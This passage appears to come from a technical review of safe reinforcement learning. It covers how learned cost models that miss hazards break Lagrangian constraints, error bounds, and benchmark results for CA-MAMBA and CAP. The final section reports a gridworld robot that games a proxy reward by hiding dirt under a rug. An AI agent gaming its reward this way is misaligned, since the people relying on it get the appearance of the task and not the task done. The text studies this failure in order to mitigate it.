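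The policy compares r − λĉ, which is 0 for the safe action and 1 − λ × 0 = 1 for the unsafe one. It chooses the unsafe action, the real episode incurs a cost of 1, and λ rises by α. This repeats in every later episode, so λ grows without limit. The policy never changes, because the predicted cost ĉ is the same for both actions.

If the model predicts half the true cost, the unsafe action is worth 1 − 0.5λ, which drops below zero once λ passes 2, and the policy switches to the safe action. With a perfect model, the switch would come once λ passed 1. Measured costs would also compensate for the worst model in the earlier toy problem, which scored the risky action at 0.08. λ would settle at 12.5, and the policy would take the risky action 10% of the time, as the budget allows.

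A uniform scaling error matters even less in CA-MAMBA, because the program standardises the reward and cost advantages separately, which cancels the error, as in Constrained GRPO. Errors that differ between states can still change the policy update.

Shmueli and Shperberg prove that after K episodes the average measured cost exceeds the budget by at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(αK), where λ_0 and λ_K are the first and last values of the multiplier. The long-run average therefore meets the budget if λ grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The example is consistent with this result because λ grows by α every episode, so the bound on the excess is 1, which equals the actual excess.

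The failure is at least visible in the measurements, because λ climbs steadily while the cost stays the same. A budget too low for any policy to meet can produce the same pattern, so an engineer who sees it should check what the model predicts for the recorded violations.

CA-MAMBA would probably avoid the exact situation in the example, because every unsafe action adds a real cost of 1 to the data for the next update, but a frozen cost model would not. Retraining may still fail when violations are very rare, since a model that always predicts zero then has a low average error. It also fails when the model's internal state omits the hazard. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

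If the model misses a hazard that keeps measured cost above the budget, λ keeps rising. The policy then gives up more and more reward to avoid the hazards that the model does predict, while still incurring cost from the missed one.

### A safety margin for prediction error

How far below the budget would imagined cost have to be to guarantee that real cost is within it? Shmueli and Shperberg start from an exact formula for the gap over H steps:

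J_C − Ĵ_C = Σ γᵗ[B_c(t) + γB_V(t)], summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

J_C is the real discounted cost, Ĵ_C is the imagined one, and γ is the discount factor. B_c(t) is the average amount by which the model underestimates the cost of step t. B_V(t) is the average amount by which it underestimates later costs because it mispredicts the next state. Both averages are over the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes in the real environment.

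Let ε_c be a limit on the size of B_c at every step. Let ε_P limit the average error in predicting the next state, measured as the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any event. If costs span a range of c_max, the gap is at most

Δ = ε_c Σ γᵗ + c_max ε_P Σ tγᵗ.

A policy with an imagined cost of at most b − Δ then has a real cost of at most b over those steps. For CA-MAMBA's 14 steps and γ = 0.99, Δ is 13.1ε_c + 83.2c_max ε_P. The second term has the larger coefficient because one wrongly predicted state can distort the cost of every later step.

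The margin is too large to be useful in practice. In the robot tasks, c_max is about 1 and ε_c is about 0.004, so the first term is only 0.05. A budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode is about 0.33 per 14-step window, so ε_P would have to be below roughly 0.003 for the margin to fit within the budget. The best available estimates of ε_P are upper bounds of about 0.7 per agent, and any value above 0.16 makes the margin larger than the biggest gap any model could produce.

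Because the cost error is an average over visited states, the margin can also change while the model stays the same. In the example with two actions, a policy that takes the unsafe action 1% of the time has an average cost error of 0.01. If training leads the policy to take that action every time, the error rises to 1. The theorem correctly does not certify that policy, but a designer cannot calculate ε_c without finding the missed cost.

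Ma, Bastani and colleagues had proved a similar bound in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with the error averaged over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. Their method, CAP, adds a penalty κu to each predicted cost, where u measures the model's uncertainty, and raises or lowers κ according to measured cost. On a simulated robot with a speed limit, CAP had fewer than 2 episodes over the limit in 100,000 steps of training. PPO-Lagrangian needed a million steps to reach a similar return and had 108 such episodes.

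CAP can miss a hazard in the same way, because κ has no effect where u is zero. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that uncertainty can stay low when a model is wrong. In one test, a simulated car drove over a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Disagreement between several learned predictors stayed low, and the safety filter that relied on it failed to prevent a crash. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image, and it intervened in time. This comparison cannot detect cases where the model predicts the next state correctly but misjudges its harm.

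### Fewer interactions, but many missed budgets

Shmueli and Shperberg tested CA-MAMBA on battles from the game StarCraft, with 12 maps and two budgets for each. The cost is the number of units lost, plus any survivors if enemies remain at the end, so a team can't keep its cost low by hiding. The baselines learn without a world model. MAPPO-Lagrangian is a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian, and MACPO restricts each policy update to keep the cost within budget. Each cell gives the average cost, then the win rate:

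| Battle (budget) | CA-MAMBA, 100,000 interactions | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 100,000 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines against 8 (0) | 2.05 / 95% | 8.00 / 0% | 5.67 / 61% | 0.90 / 100% |
| 3 marines against 3 (1) | 0.60 / 96% | 3.00 / 0% | 0.05 / 100% | 0.02 / 100% |
| 9 mixed units a side (4) | 4.83 / 79% | 9.00 / 0% | 2.08 / 96% | 0.37 / 100% |
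| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots (1) | 2.47 / 31% | 3.00 / 0% | 3.02 / 0% | 3.00 / 0% |

After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both baselines, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, in 23 of the 24 combinations of map and budget, and a higher win rate in 22. MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed 10 to 20 times as many interactions to match it. After 5 million interactions, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead on both measures in 18 combinations, while MACPO still won no battles in 16.

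CA-MAMBA reduces the number of interactions needed for training but not the computing time. In the marine battle, it took about 16 hours to complete 100,000 interactions, while MAPPO-Lagrangian completed a million in about 6 hours.

CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 nonzero budgets and none of the 12 budgets of zero. On three robot tasks with a speed limit and a budget of 25, it met the budget every time after a million interactions and earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as either baseline. But it was not safer during training. On one of these tasks, its costs above the budget totaled about 14,500, while MACPO, whose robot had barely learned to move, had almost none.

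To find out whether the cost predictions or the multiplier caused the missed budgets, Shmueli and Shperberg compared several ways of setting λ on the marine battle and on HalfCheetah, a robot controlled by two agents:

| How the program sets λ | Marines: cost | Marines: win rate | Marines: final λ | HalfCheetah: cost, budget 5 | HalfCheetah: cost, budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From measured cost | 2.05 | 95% | 0.54 | 18.2 | 16.6 |
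| From imagined cost | 2.49 | 95% | 0.22 | 29.1 | 87.0 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 1 | 0.6–2.4 | 1.2–2.7 |
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% | 0 | 473.7 | 399.5 |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% | 5 | – | – |

With λ fixed at 0, the policy ignores cost, so the drop from 5.28 to 1.75 at λ = 1 shows that the predicted costs contain useful information. The learned multiplier was probably too slow, since each real episode moves it by only 0.00004 times the gap between cost and budget. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 5, fixing λ at 1 met the budget in all six runs and earned about the same reward as the learned multiplier, which exceeded the budget by a factor of 3.6. Setting λ high from the start doesn't solve the problem, because at λ = 5 the marines learned to avoid fighting and never won.

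The direct evidence for using measured cost is weaker than the theoretical argument. Each average covers only three runs. The difference on the marine battle could easily be chance, and the three imagined-cost runs behind the 87.0 varied very widely. Shmueli and Shperberg also haven't measured how often the cost predictor identifies the steps on which a unit dies. Its low average error doesn't measure this, because a predictor that spread the same total cost evenly over all steps would have the same average.

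### When the cost measures the gap exactly

A designer who can write down the cost avoids this blind spot. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a robot on a 5 × 5 grid should carry four units of dirt to a bin, one at a time. The robot's reward is a proxy, the number of cells that a cheap sensor registers as clean, so hiding dirt under a rug earns as much as picking it up. The true reward counts only deliveries. The cost is 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it still holds a unit when the episode ends.

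Every unit that disappears from the sensor's view is delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands. Each of these adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to either the true reward or the cost, so over any episode

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost.

If a program stops the robot from exceeding a cost of K, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei proves this but doesn't test a hard cap. The experiment instead subtracts the cost from the training reward, with λ fixed at 2.

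The robot trained without the penalty covered two units of dirt and delivered none. The one trained with the penalty covered none and delivered two of the four. Osei describes the second policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the paper's check of the identity gives it a cost of 1, which must be a unit that the robot picked up and never delivered. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and, apparently unlike the other, took half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

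The exact guarantee also depends on information that designers rarely have. By the identity, the proxy gain minus the cost equals the true reward, even though Osei stresses that the robot never receives the true reward in training. Anyone who can write down this cost could therefore have written down the right objective.

With a learned cost, the guarantee fails by the amount of cost the model misses. If a detector never registers the rug, a robot that covers all four units has a proxy gain of 4 and a predicted cost of 0. Even with a cap of K = 0, the formula then guarantees four deliveries when there were none.
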